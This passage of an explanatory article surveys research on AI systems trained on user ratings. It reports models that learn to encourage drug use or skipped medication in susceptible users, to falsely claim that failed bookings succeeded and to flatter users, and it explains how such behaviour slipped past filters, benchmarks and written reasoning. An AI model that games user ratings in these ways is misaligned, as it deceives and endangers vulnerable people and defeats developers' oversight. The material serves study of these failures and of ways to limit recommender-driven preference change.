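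2. A second language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.
3. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely.

The training algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits this kind of data because it does not need a pair of replies to the same message. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising. The simulated users came from four environments, with about 128,000 opening situations in total.

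| Environment | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk: a user is tempted by drugs, theft, violence or the like | Approval of the behaviour | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking-assistance: the booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | A reply that mentions no error | To claim success, change the subject or talk the user out of booking |
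| Action-advice: a user is unsure whether to do something harmful | Replies that come after a pleasant experience of doing it | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political-questions: a user's question hints at their politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before training, the model almost always behaved acceptably, apart from some action-advice cases and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. On the most dangerous therapy-talk topics, the rate of harmful replies to users who rewarded them reached 100%. In one example, a chef who had stayed off heroin since an overdose asked about taking a small dose before a critic's visit, and the model called it a great idea. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

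Giving the simulated users bad taste did not guarantee this result. The model's safety training discouraged the replies those users rated highest, and the algorithm could find such replies only if the model happened to write them.

### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Most people who ask a therapist for help with an addiction do not want encouragement to continue, so Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of therapy-talk user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to responses that approved of their harmful behaviour, while the rest preferred appropriate advice. The memory notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

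Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating the other 98% appropriately. The gameable users fared about as badly as when they were a larger share of users.

For example, Williams and colleagues gave the trained model the same message from Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife, with two different sets of notes about him. When the notes described him as open to feedback about his anger, the model praised his honesty and suggested looking for the causes. When they described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

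An invented example shows why training favours this split. Suppose that 98 of 100 users rate sound advice 8 and encouragement 3, and the other two do the reverse. Sound advice for everyone averages 7.9, encouragement for everyone averages 3.1, and giving each group what it likes averages 8.0. The tailored policy beats sound advice for everyone by only 0.1, so a developer watching the average rating would hardly notice the change.

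In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. For example, a model can learn about Paris even when less than 5% of its training data is about Paris. If they are right, a popular assistant could learn to exploit a very small fraction of its users, because even that fraction would supply many examples.

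The model also needs a way to recognize these users. In follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable and the clues varied. When the only clue was a liking for red or blue things, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from signs of gullibility. When the opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, it had to rely on the user's later replies and made more mistakes. Williams and colleagues report that in these cases, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of conversations with other users.

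When gameable users are rare, it takes clearer clues to identify them. With the invented ratings above, encouragement raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else to make that likely. The notes in the 2% experiment were clear enough, but real users may be harder to tell apart.

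### Influencing the rating and influencing the person

In the therapy-talk experiment, the model learned which users would reward which reply, but the users' preferences stayed the same throughout. The "gullible" users followed a script that always rewarded approval, so their ratings did not reflect gullibility. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person. A real person might well relapse after such advice, but the reward did not depend on whether they did.

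In booking-assistance, the model raised its rating by giving the user a false belief. The user would discover the truth on arriving at the restaurant, after the model had earned its reward.

Action-advice is the clearest case of influence on what a person does. In one conversation, a simulated transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection. The trained model suggested taking a little break. Another language model estimated how likely the patient was to skip the dose, and the simulation used that estimate to decide whether they did. The patient skipped it and reported feeling wonderful. Happy users tend to give higher ratings in the next turn.

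This is the indirect route in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, except that the reply changes a user's choice rather than an interest, and that choice changes a later reward. Williams and colleagues measured harm here by how often users took the action, and training greatly increased that frequency. But the experiment did not test for a lasting change in preferences, since someone can skip one dose without coming to care less about their health.

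The conversations had at most two turns, which was enough for the model to gain from the user's choice. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to a weak training method, so the result provides little evidence about whether longer planning horizons make manipulation worse.

### Why filters and benchmarks missed it

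Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into every round. This barely reduced the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the training set.

They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the several versions they tried solved the problem. In therapy-talk, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, yet the assistant still learned to write them. Among the conversations that passed, slightly worse advice received higher ratings than better advice, and the assistant appears to have extrapolated from the difference. Eventually the filter rejected almost all of the assistant's therapy-talk conversations. The same filter would have blocked most of the harm in therapy-talk and political-questions if it had been applied to finished replies instead of training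 data.

In booking-assistance, the filter made the behaviour harder to detect. It stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. For instance, it told someone who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because removing one form of manipulation leaves room for another as long as the ratings still reward manipulation.

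Public benchmarks barely detected the change. Two of them measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One tests whether a user's suggestion affects the model's answers to quiz questions, and the other tests whether a user's opinion of a piece of work affects the model's feedback on it. A third benchmark measures toxic language. Higher scores are worse on all three.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
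|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original model because the benchmark questions contained none of the clues that triggered its harmful replies. Adding safety data made the scores much better than the original's but left most of the harm in place, so a developer relying on the scores would have been falsely reassured. In the discussion under their blog post, Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could include each user's memory in evaluations, which would probably catch some but not all of the harmful behaviour.

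The models' written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When Williams and colleagues asked trained models to reason before answering, some wrote that they were exploiting a user's dependence, but more often they described the harmful advice as good for the user.

### How far simulated users can stand in for real ones

Language models played all the users, and the researchers wrote the susceptibility into those models' instructions. For example, the model that rated replies to a gameable overspender was told that this user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. Other parts of the set-up also favoured harmful behaviour. The booking tool always failed, and the assistant was told that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one. In the action-advice setting, simulated users who took the harmful action consistently enjoyed it.

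Williams and colleagues acknowledge most of this but reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it does. They argue that it can emerge even if only a few real users reward harmful replies, because a model can single out a small group. They find it plausible that some users would reward such replies, since people like to hear their views confirmed, rate advice before its effects appear, and cannot see everything an assistant does. Training on real users would have been expensive and ethically difficult, so they point instead to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, which found similar effects with human annotators in lower-stakes tasks.

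Given the reply, susceptible users probably exist. Whether a deployed assistant would learn to exploit them also depends on how often these users give ratings, how easily it can identify them from their messages, and what other rewards the developer uses.

Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimize user feedback. One of these platforms belonged to CHAI Research, which has published work on training chatbots for engagement. They say this training could have produced the behaviour, but nobody has shown that it did.

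### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder failure reached the public when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

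The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

Suppose, for example, that a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the frank reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though the frank one still scores higher on the main reward.

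OpenAI's checks before release had the same bias as its training. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and most other evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive user results and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to block releases over behavioural problems even when user tests looked good. Such evaluations could catch a model that flatters everyone, but Williams and colleagues' results suggest they could miss one that behaves badly only with certain users.

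The episode is good evidence that rewarding a model for favorable user ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a deployed assistant. But OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish tests of each change separately. Its account also does not show that the model singled out susceptible people or changed what anyone wanted.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This resembles lengthening a recommender's horizon to reduce clickbait. OpenAI's change should discourage flattery that users come to regret, but it could also reward an assistant for making people depend on it, if dependent users report being satisfied.

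*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that tuning models for warmth raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11 points when the user also stated a belief. The models learned a warm style directly, not from user ratings, but a developer who trains on ratings from users who prefer warm replies could face the same trade-off.

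Rewarding longer conversations carries a different risk. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), an expression of romantic interest by the user or the chatbot predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long, and a chatbot's misrepresentation of its own sentience predicted that it would be more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and people already attached to a chatbot may have talked to it for longer anyway. But if such messages do prolong conversations, a reward for length would favour them.

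To find out whether training on ratings changes people as well as replies, researchers would have to measure both. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the United States, Britain and India that record how often a model uses manipulative tactics and, separately, whether participants change their beliefs and their choices, which have real stakes. Running the same tests on a model before and after training on user ratings would show whether the training had increased the model's influence over people's decisions.

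## Estimating and penalizing induced preference shifts

Before-and-after tests like these can detect influence only once people have used the system. In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way for a platform to estimate, before deploying a new recommender, how it would change users' preferences. The platform could then compare the predicted changes with changes it considers safe, and train the recommender with a penalty for departing from the safe ones.

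### Learning how preferences change

To infer preferences from the slates and choices in a platform's logs, the method needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how people with given preferences choose. Carroll and colleagues use a version of the conditional logit model. If *s* is the slate and *u* the user's preferences, the probability of choosing an item of type *x* is

P(x | s, u) ∝ P(s = x) · e^(β x·u).

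Here P(s = x) is the share of the slate that consists of that type, *x*·*u* is the value the user gets from it, and β sets how consistently people choose what they like. Suppose half of a slate matches a user's taste exactly and has a value of 1, while the other half has a value of 0. The user picks a matching item 73% of the time if β is 1, and 98% of the time if β is 4.

The estimate then takes four steps:

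1. The platform collects logs of slates and choices from recommenders it has already used.
2. It trains a neural network to turn a user's history into a set of probabilities for their preferences at the next step. The choice model converts these into probabilities for the next choice, and training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the choices people made.
3. The new recommender picks a slate for a given history. The trained model simulates the user's choice, and the platform adds both to the history.
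4. The platform repeats this for as many steps as it wants to look ahead, runs the simulation many times and averages the predicted preferences.

The new recommender may produce histories unlike any in the logs, so the network has to generalize. Carroll and colleagues expect it to generalize better if the logs come from many different recommenders.

Earlier recommendations may already have changed existing users' preferences, so the method includes a second network that infers a person's initial preferences from their later choices. A third network uses those initial preferences to predict how the person would have changed under a different recommender. The penalty compares the user with this prediction.

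### Safe shifts and the distance from them

Carroll and colleagues name a few preference changes they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and treat large departures from them as suspect, without trying to define a harmful change. They offer two versions of safe shifts.

The cruder baseline assumes no change at all, so it compares the user's preferences with their initial ones. But people also change without a recommender's help, so the other baseline is what Carroll and colleagues call natural preference shifts. Ideally, these are the changes a person would go through with access to all content, the capacity to take it in, and full control over how their preferences developed. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so Carroll and colleagues substitute the preferences the user would develop with a recommender that picks items at random.

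To measure how far a recommender π departs from a safe shift, they take the items people chose under π and ask how much less engaging those items would have been to someone with the safe preferences:

D(u^π, u^safe) = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ^π − xₜ · uₜ^safe],

where the sum runs over all time steps and E stands for the expected value.

The experiment represents every item and every taste as a vector of length 1 on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste. Suppose a user who started at 130° now has a taste at 270° and chooses an item at 270°. The item is worth cos 0° = 1 by their current taste and cos 140° = −0.77 by their initial taste, so this step adds 1 − (−0.77) = 1.77 to the distance from the initial taste. If a random feed would have taken the same user to 80°, the item is worth −0.98 by that taste, and the step's distance from the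 natural shift is 1.98.

This distance depends on the items as well as the tastes, so it is not a distance in the usual mathematical sense. If the same user had chosen an item at 200°, halfway between the old taste and the new one, its value would be 0.34 under either taste, and the distance would be zero despite a shift of 140°. With an item at 130°, the distance would be −1.77. The measure therefore detects whether a recommender is serving tastes that the user would not otherwise have had, but it can miss a change in taste that the recommender doesn't exploit. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace it.

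### The penalized objective

The recommender's training objective is engagement minus the two distances, each with its own weight. Let *C* be the total value of the chosen items by the user's current preferences, *I* their value by the initial preferences, and *N* their value by the natural ones. The distances are then *C* − *I* and *C* − *N*, and the objective is

C − ν₁(C − I) − ν₂(C − N) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)C + ν₁I + ν₂N.

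Dividing by 1 − ν₁ − ν₂ does not affect which policy is best, as long as that number is positive. The result is the form that Carroll and colleagues publish,

C + ν₁′I + ν₂′N,

where ν₁′ = ν₁/(1 − ν₁ − ν₂), and likewise for ν₂′. They set both new weights to 1, which corresponds to original weights of one third each. If the original weights added up to 1, the user's current preferences would drop out of the objective altogether. If they added up to more, the recommender would gain by showing things the user currently disliked.

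With equal weights, the item at 270° in the example scores 1 − 0.77 − 0.98 = −0.75. If the user had stayed at 130° and chosen an item at 130°, the score would have been 1 + 1 + 0.64 = 2.64. Engagement is 1 in both cases, so an ordinary recommender would score them equally.

The penalty leaves the recommender's incentive to change the user in place but lowers the reward for acting on it, whereas path-specific objectives try to remove the incentive.

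### A test on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because real people's preferences are not available for checking the estimates. The simulated users' initial tastes, represented as angles on a circle, clustered around 130°. The consistency of their choices, β, varied around the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. A recommender could therefore gain engagement by moving users to 270°, where they would more reliably pick the items that suited them. Russell described this incentive to make people more predictable.

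The rule for how the simulated users' tastes changed came from an economic theory of chosen preferences. Users expected future slates to resemble the most common items in the current one. They tended to adopt tastes that such slates would satisfy, while still giving weight to their current tastes.

The logs contained 10,000 interaction histories of ten steps each, with 7,500 used for training and 2,500 for checking the predictions. The network predicted users' next preferences nearly as well as an exact calculation that used the true rule for how preferences changed. It also reproduced how preferences changed on average under a random recommender. Its estimates of how particular users' preferences would have changed under a different recommender were somewhat less accurate.

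Carroll and colleagues then trained myopic and long-horizon recommenders on the simulated users, with and without the penalty. The long-horizon recommenders used a discount factor of 0.99.

| Value of the chosen items | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
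| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement by driving users' tastes away from where they started and concentrating them in one region. Judged by users' initial tastes, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, but less strongly. Under a random feed, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

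With the penalty, users of the long-horizon recommender stayed closer to both baselines. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but that few commercial platforms would accept willingly. The combined score rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but the penalized recommender was trained on that score, so the rise shows that the training worked and is only weak evidence that the score measures something worth having. The plots of users' preferences, which visibly moved less with the penalty, are better evidence of that.

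The penalized long-horizon recommender's distance from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21, or −0.93. Its users chose items that suited their initial preferences better than their current ones, so their preferences had changed somewhat even though the penalty did not detect it.

Adding a penalty to the myopic recommender raised engagement from 5.71 to 6.20. This can happen because the table's figures are totals over the whole interaction, which neither myopic recommender was optimizing. The penalty changed what the recommender showed early on, and this presumably happened to leave users with tastes that brought more engagement later. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "somewhat arbitrary", and the figures are no reason to expect a penalty to increase engagement elsewhere.

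### Training without touching real users

A platform could not responsibly train an unpenalized recommender on real people to measure how far it would shift their preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the training inside the learned model of users, then tested the resulting recommenders on the simulated users that model had been trained to imitate. Each cell of the next table gives the true value first and the learned model's estimate second. All four recommenders have long horizons.

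| Value of the chosen items (true / estimated) | Trained on users, no penalty | Trained on users, penalized | Trained in the model, no penalty | Trained in the model, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 7.49 / 5.58 | 5.28 / 5.42 | 6.40 / 6.49 | 5.48 / 5.78 |
| By initial preferences | −0.08 / 1.28 | 6.21 / 5.57 | −1.24 / −0.80 | 5.61 / 4.94 |
| By natural preferences | −1.09 / 2.05 | 4.57 / 3.88 | −1.83 / 1.48 | 4.43 / 4.41 |
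| Combined score | 6.33 / 8.91 | 16.05 / 14.87 | 3.36 / 7.17 | 15.52 / 15.15 |

The penalized recommender trained entirely in the model reached a true combined score of 15.52, close to the 16.05 reached by the one trained on the users themselves. This is the most encouraging result for practical use, because a platform could train such a recommender from old logs.

The estimates are less reliable as a safety check. They were slightly too low for the penalized recommenders and much too high for the unpenalized ones. The unpenalized recommender trained in the model had an estimated score of 7.17 and a true score of 3.36. When scored by natural preferences, both unpenalized recommenders had positive estimates but negative true values. The errors are largest for the recommenders that a platform most needs to catch, perhaps because those recommenders create histories unlike the ones in the logs.

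Carroll and colleagues emphasize that the estimates still ranked the policies correctly. The estimates did rank every penalized recommender correctly against every unpenalized one, but they reversed the order of the two penalized ones. They also left out most of the engagement lost to the penalty. For the recommenders trained on users, the estimated loss was 3%, a tenth of the actual loss.

The logs were also favourable to the method. In half of the histories, the recommender showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time, as the random recommender always does. A real platform's logs might contain very little random recommendation, which would make the natural baseline harder to estimate.

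### Objections to the method, and the replies

The method can recover preferences only if its choice model is roughly right. Suppose half the items in a slate are at 0° and half are at 180°, and a user picks a 0° item 88% of the time. If β is 1, the user's taste is at 0°, but if β is 4, it is about 76° away. The same clicks fit both, so an analyst who assumes the wrong β will misjudge the taste, and may mistake a change in β, which is how consistently someone chooses, for a change in what they like.

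Carroll and colleagues reply that some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable. Standard methods for learning hidden states and choices together require the states to change linearly and the analyst to know how many dimensions they have. Earlier simulations of preference change assumed much more, since their designers wrote the entire rule by which users changed. Carroll and colleagues also tested the method with a wrong map of β around the circle. The preference estimates remained close to the best possible, although larger errors in the map made them worse. A wrong choice model also predicted choices less accurately, which a platform could measure on real data. The alternative is to compare behaviour directly without estimating preferences.

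Another objection to the random feed is that it itself influences users. In the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, even random recommendations eventually drove users' interests to extremes. A random selection also reflects whatever the catalogue contains. If 60% of a platform's videos are celebrity gossip, the "natural" user is someone who has been watching mostly gossip. The experiment avoided this problem by using a catalogue with equal amounts of everything. Carroll and colleagues present the random feed only as an approximation to having no recommender, useful because it removes the recommender's own choices.

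The penalty also treats changes people want the same as changes they don't. Suppose a listener's taste starts at 0° and, after a year of enjoyable discoveries, points to 90°, while a random feed would have left it at 0°. With equal weights, the item that scores highest lies in the direction of the sum of these three taste vectors, at about 27°. That item is worth only 0.45 to the listener now, although the catalogue has items worth 1, and the recommender would keep steering them back towards their old taste.

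Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method will penalize some harmless recommenders, because their list of safe shifts is unlikely to be complete. They say that a large departure from those shifts should prompt investigation rather than count as proof of manipulation. They also don't want a system that keeps people's tastes fixed. They combine several measures because no single one captures what is good for the user, and they argue that existing systems already make a choice by giving preference change a value of zero. A designer with evidence that some other change is welcome could add it to the safe list.

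In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues are more critical of this approach. They point out that judging by natural preferences means giving up on helping people develop beyond where they would have gone anyway. Although the approach is meant to discourage influence, judging by someone's initial or natural preferences can even reward changing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek badly wants to be a poet but does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but once he became a poet he would hate the life. By his initial preferences, the best policy is still to turn him into a poet and keep him one. Carroll and colleagues also consider forbidding any departure from the natural course, but find that in most of their examples this would only permit doing nothing.

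The 2022 paper acknowledges most of the experiment's limits. Carroll and colleagues chose the environment so that a long-horizon recommender would gain from changing its users. The simulated users had to pick something from every slate, so they could not leave. Real people's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, and learning how those change might take far more, and more varied, data than the simulation needed.

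### Later methods for limiting drift

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, replace the penalty with a fixed limit. A penalty can be outweighed by enough extra engagement, but a limit cannot. They compare a person's expected preferences θ under the recommender π with those under a baseline policy π₀, and call the gap at time *t*

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]),

where *d* is some measure of distance. A recommender is acceptable only if the gap never exceeds a maximum δ_max and the sum of the gaps over the whole period stays within a budget *B*. The baseline can vary with the purpose. For a teaching system it might be a human tutor, which would permit much of the change that learners want.

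Because the budget adds up the gap at every step, even a small permanent change eventually exceeds it. With a budget of 1, a lasting gap of 0.1 stays within the limit for ten steps and then breaks it, so *B* has to grow with the period under study. Comparing averages can also hide large shifts. If a recommender is equally likely to push someone to +1 or to −1 on a political scale, and the baseline would have left them at 0, the average gap is zero. Measuring the distance between whole distributions of preferences would detect these shifts. Kanwal and Tran ran no experiment, and they leave the distance measure, the limits and the choice of baseline open.

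Other researchers have focused on the preferences users end up with. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes between methods that take a model of preference change from the literature and those that learn one from data, as Carroll and colleagues did. Researchers who take a model from the literature can prove results, but they have to assume how people change.

Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, study a recommender that never shows harmful content, but whose users may reject its suggestions and find such content elsewhere. The objective is the probability of a click minus λ times the probability of a harmful choice. If *p* is the click probability and *h* the chance that a choice made elsewhere is harmful, this equals

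p − λ(1 − p)h = (1 + λh)p − λh.

If preferences are fixed, *h* is a constant, so the best policy is to maximize clicks whatever the value of λ. Even a heavy penalty for harm would not change the recommendations.

The penalty begins to matter once the model lets tastes change. In Chee and colleagues' model, a user's taste moves towards each item they consume, while their original disposition pulls it back. A popular thriller may win clicks now but draw the user towards violent films, which raises *h*. A platform that retrains regularly roughly alternates between choosing the best recommendations for the user's current taste and updating the taste. Chee and colleagues prove that this approach can be arbitrarily bad, because each round just maximizes clicks. Their algorithm instead calculates how a small change in the recommendations would alter the taste the user eventually settles into, and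 adjusts the recommendations accordingly.

They tested it on tastes estimated from the film ratings of 100 users, in five genres with 100 films each. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any category, such as violence or profanity. The weight λ was 100.

| Genre (click probability / harm probability) | Accounts for changing tastes | Assumes fixed tastes | Random |
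|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.810 / 0.055 | 0.778 / 0.071 | 0.487 / 0.162 |
| Adventure | 0.676 / 0.041 | 0.645 / 0.048 | 0.303 / 0.095 |
| Comedy | 0.717 / 0.045 | 0.645 / 0.062 | 0.306 / 0.116 |
| Fantasy | 0.649 / 0.034 | 0.603 / 0.040 | 0.223 / 0.082 |
| Science fiction | 0.812 / 0.037 | 0.749 / 0.054 | 0.385 / 0.129 |

In every genre, accounting for changes in taste gave more clicks and less harm than assuming fixed tastes. The largest improvement in the objective that Chee and colleagues report is 77%, for science fiction, compared with random recommendations. Compared with the policy that assumes fixed tastes, the improvement in that genre is 37%. The alternating method did about as well in fantasy, with slightly more clicks and the same level of harm.

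The algorithm avoided losing clicks because it recommends films that are unlike the harmful ones and that users *become* more likely to click on. It reduces harm partly by changing people's tastes, which its objective does not penalize.

*Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller that recommends content while limiting shifts toward extreme political opinions. It represents each opinion as a number between −1 and 1 and balances clicks against a penalty on opinions outside a moderate range. A neural network estimates people's opinions from their clicks, and a Kalman filter estimates how each person's opinion responds to what the system shows them and everyone else, including who influences whom. The controller then adjusts the recommendations in small steps, waiting each time for opinions to settle.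 In simulations it significantly reduced polarization while keeping engagement high. But training the neural network requires examples of people's settled opinions, which click logs do not contain.

This controller penalizes opinions outside a moderate range, regardless of what the person would have thought without the recommender. Suppose the range runs from −0.2 to 0.2, and someone would hold an opinion of 0.8 with no recommender. The penalty is (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36, and the system can cut it to 0.09 by moving the opinion to 0.5. Carroll and colleagues' penalty would count that move as a departure from the natural course.

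*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) adds content creators, who adapt their material to the audience that the recommender sends them. If the recommender gives each user the content closest to their opinion, creators form clusters. The paper's alternative also takes into account the people who influence a user, up to *d* steps away in the social network. A larger *d* gives fewer clusters but lower satisfaction. The paper defines satisfaction by how close the content is to the user's current opinion, so satisfaction, like engagement, can rise because the opinion has moved towards the content.

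The tools for limiting drift can also be used to produce it. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024) proposes a controller that predicts how opinions will evolve and uses the predictions to maximize engagement. Research on "proactive recommendation" tries to guide users towards chosen items or topics while keeping them satisfied, whether to break up filter bubbles or to place advertisements. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026), which uses such guidance to give items fairer exposure, notes that most earlier work does not clearly specify how to choose the targets. The learned user model in Carroll and colleagues' experiment could also be used to steer users. When they trained a recommender in that model without the penalty, it had the lowest combined score of all.

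Users can also limit drift themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the earlier work on users who click less when their opinions drift too far by placing them in a social network. When such a user declines an item, only their friends and their own original view influence their opinion. The paper identifies conditions under which these users do better than people who follow a fixed clicking habit among others who do the same. The strategy doesn't need the platform's cooperation, but users must remember what they used to think and regard the difference as drift, which someone thoroughly persuaded by a recommender may not do.

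## Removing the incentive, and choosing whose preferences judge

The penalty that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 leaves a recommender with an incentive to change its users. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt instead calculate the reward so that the recommender gains nothing by changing the user.

Suppose a shop pays one assistant a commission on sales but fines him whenever he pressures a customer. He will still pressure customers whenever the commission is worth more than the fine. The shop pays a second assistant according to how well each customer's purchases match the shopping list they brought in. She has no reason to change customers' minds, though a chance remark of hers may still do so.

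A penalty can lead a recommender to steer users' preferences back towards the baseline, but Farquhar, Carey and Everitt want an agent with no reason to move preferences in either direction.

### Delicate states and stable ones

The method first divides the agent's environment into delicate and robust parts. A part is delicate if it is both subtle, meaning it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example of a delicate part.

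A state can be subtle for several reasons. Its possible values may have no defensible ranking, as with political views, or designers may have a ranking but be unable to describe it. The law may forbid rewarding changes to the state. For example, rewarding an agent for moving the price of an asset could amount to market manipulation. If the state is the code that calculates the reward, an agent that altered the code could also remove the penalty for altering it. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law without weighing the political consequences.

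Leaving a delicate state such as users' opinions out of the reward does not protect it, because opinions still affect clicks.

Removing the incentive to influence a delicate state makes the agent safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects of actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to be harmful. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a manipulable but stable state to a puzzle box. The box opens easily under the right pressure in the right places, but someone could fumble with it at random, or even use it as a mallet, without opening it.

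They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while hearing from many sides. But in the experiment on X described earlier, seven weeks of the algorithmic feed moved users' opinions on several issues. Nobody has shown that those shifts helped the algorithm meet its objective. If they did not, they were side effects, which stable beliefs would have resisted.

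Side effects can also be systematic. The articles that most interest someone, given their current view of the world, may also be the ones that radicalize them. A recommender built only to match current interests would then choose the same articles as one built to radicalize people. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* makes the general point that an incentive to control one variable may lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control another. A designer can disprove stability with a single example of harm, but proving it would require ruling out harm from every kind of ordinary behaviour.

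### Scoring an action as if the user had not changed

The path-specific objective scores each action by the total reward it would bring if the delicate state had developed as it would have under some default action. Let *a* be the action to be scored, ā the default action and π the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. If Z(ā) is the course the delicate state would take after the default action, the score is

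E[U(a, π, Z(ā))],

where U is the total reward. The score counts effects that travel from the action to the reward by other causal paths, and leaves out any that pass through the delicate state. Nothing the agent does now can alter Z(ā), so no chain of arrows leads from its action through the delicate state to its score. By the criterion of Everitt and colleagues, the agent therefore has no control incentive on that state.

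In the earlier example, the political post had a click probability of 0.6, or 0.4 if the user held the calmer opinions that a cookery post would have produced. Suppose the cookery post has a click probability of 0.5. An ordinary recommender compares 0.6 with 0.5 and shows the political post. With the cookery post as the default, the political post's path-specific score is 0.4 and the cookery post's is 0.5, so the recommender shows the cookery post. It would still show a political post that the calmer user would click on with probability 0.7.

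Designers have to estimate how the delicate state would have developed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt offer three ways to do it.

| Method | How the delicate state develops in the score | What designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | As it would if a trusted default policy made the choices | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | According to a rule about how it usually changes | Knowledge of its natural course |
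| Fixed state | It stays as it is | A record of the state, and little natural change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two rougher substitutes. Whichever method designers choose, the estimate must not depend on the action being scored, even indirectly. If designers used the agent's own policy as the baseline and let the state respond to its actions, the result would be ordinary reinforcement learning, and the incentive would remain.

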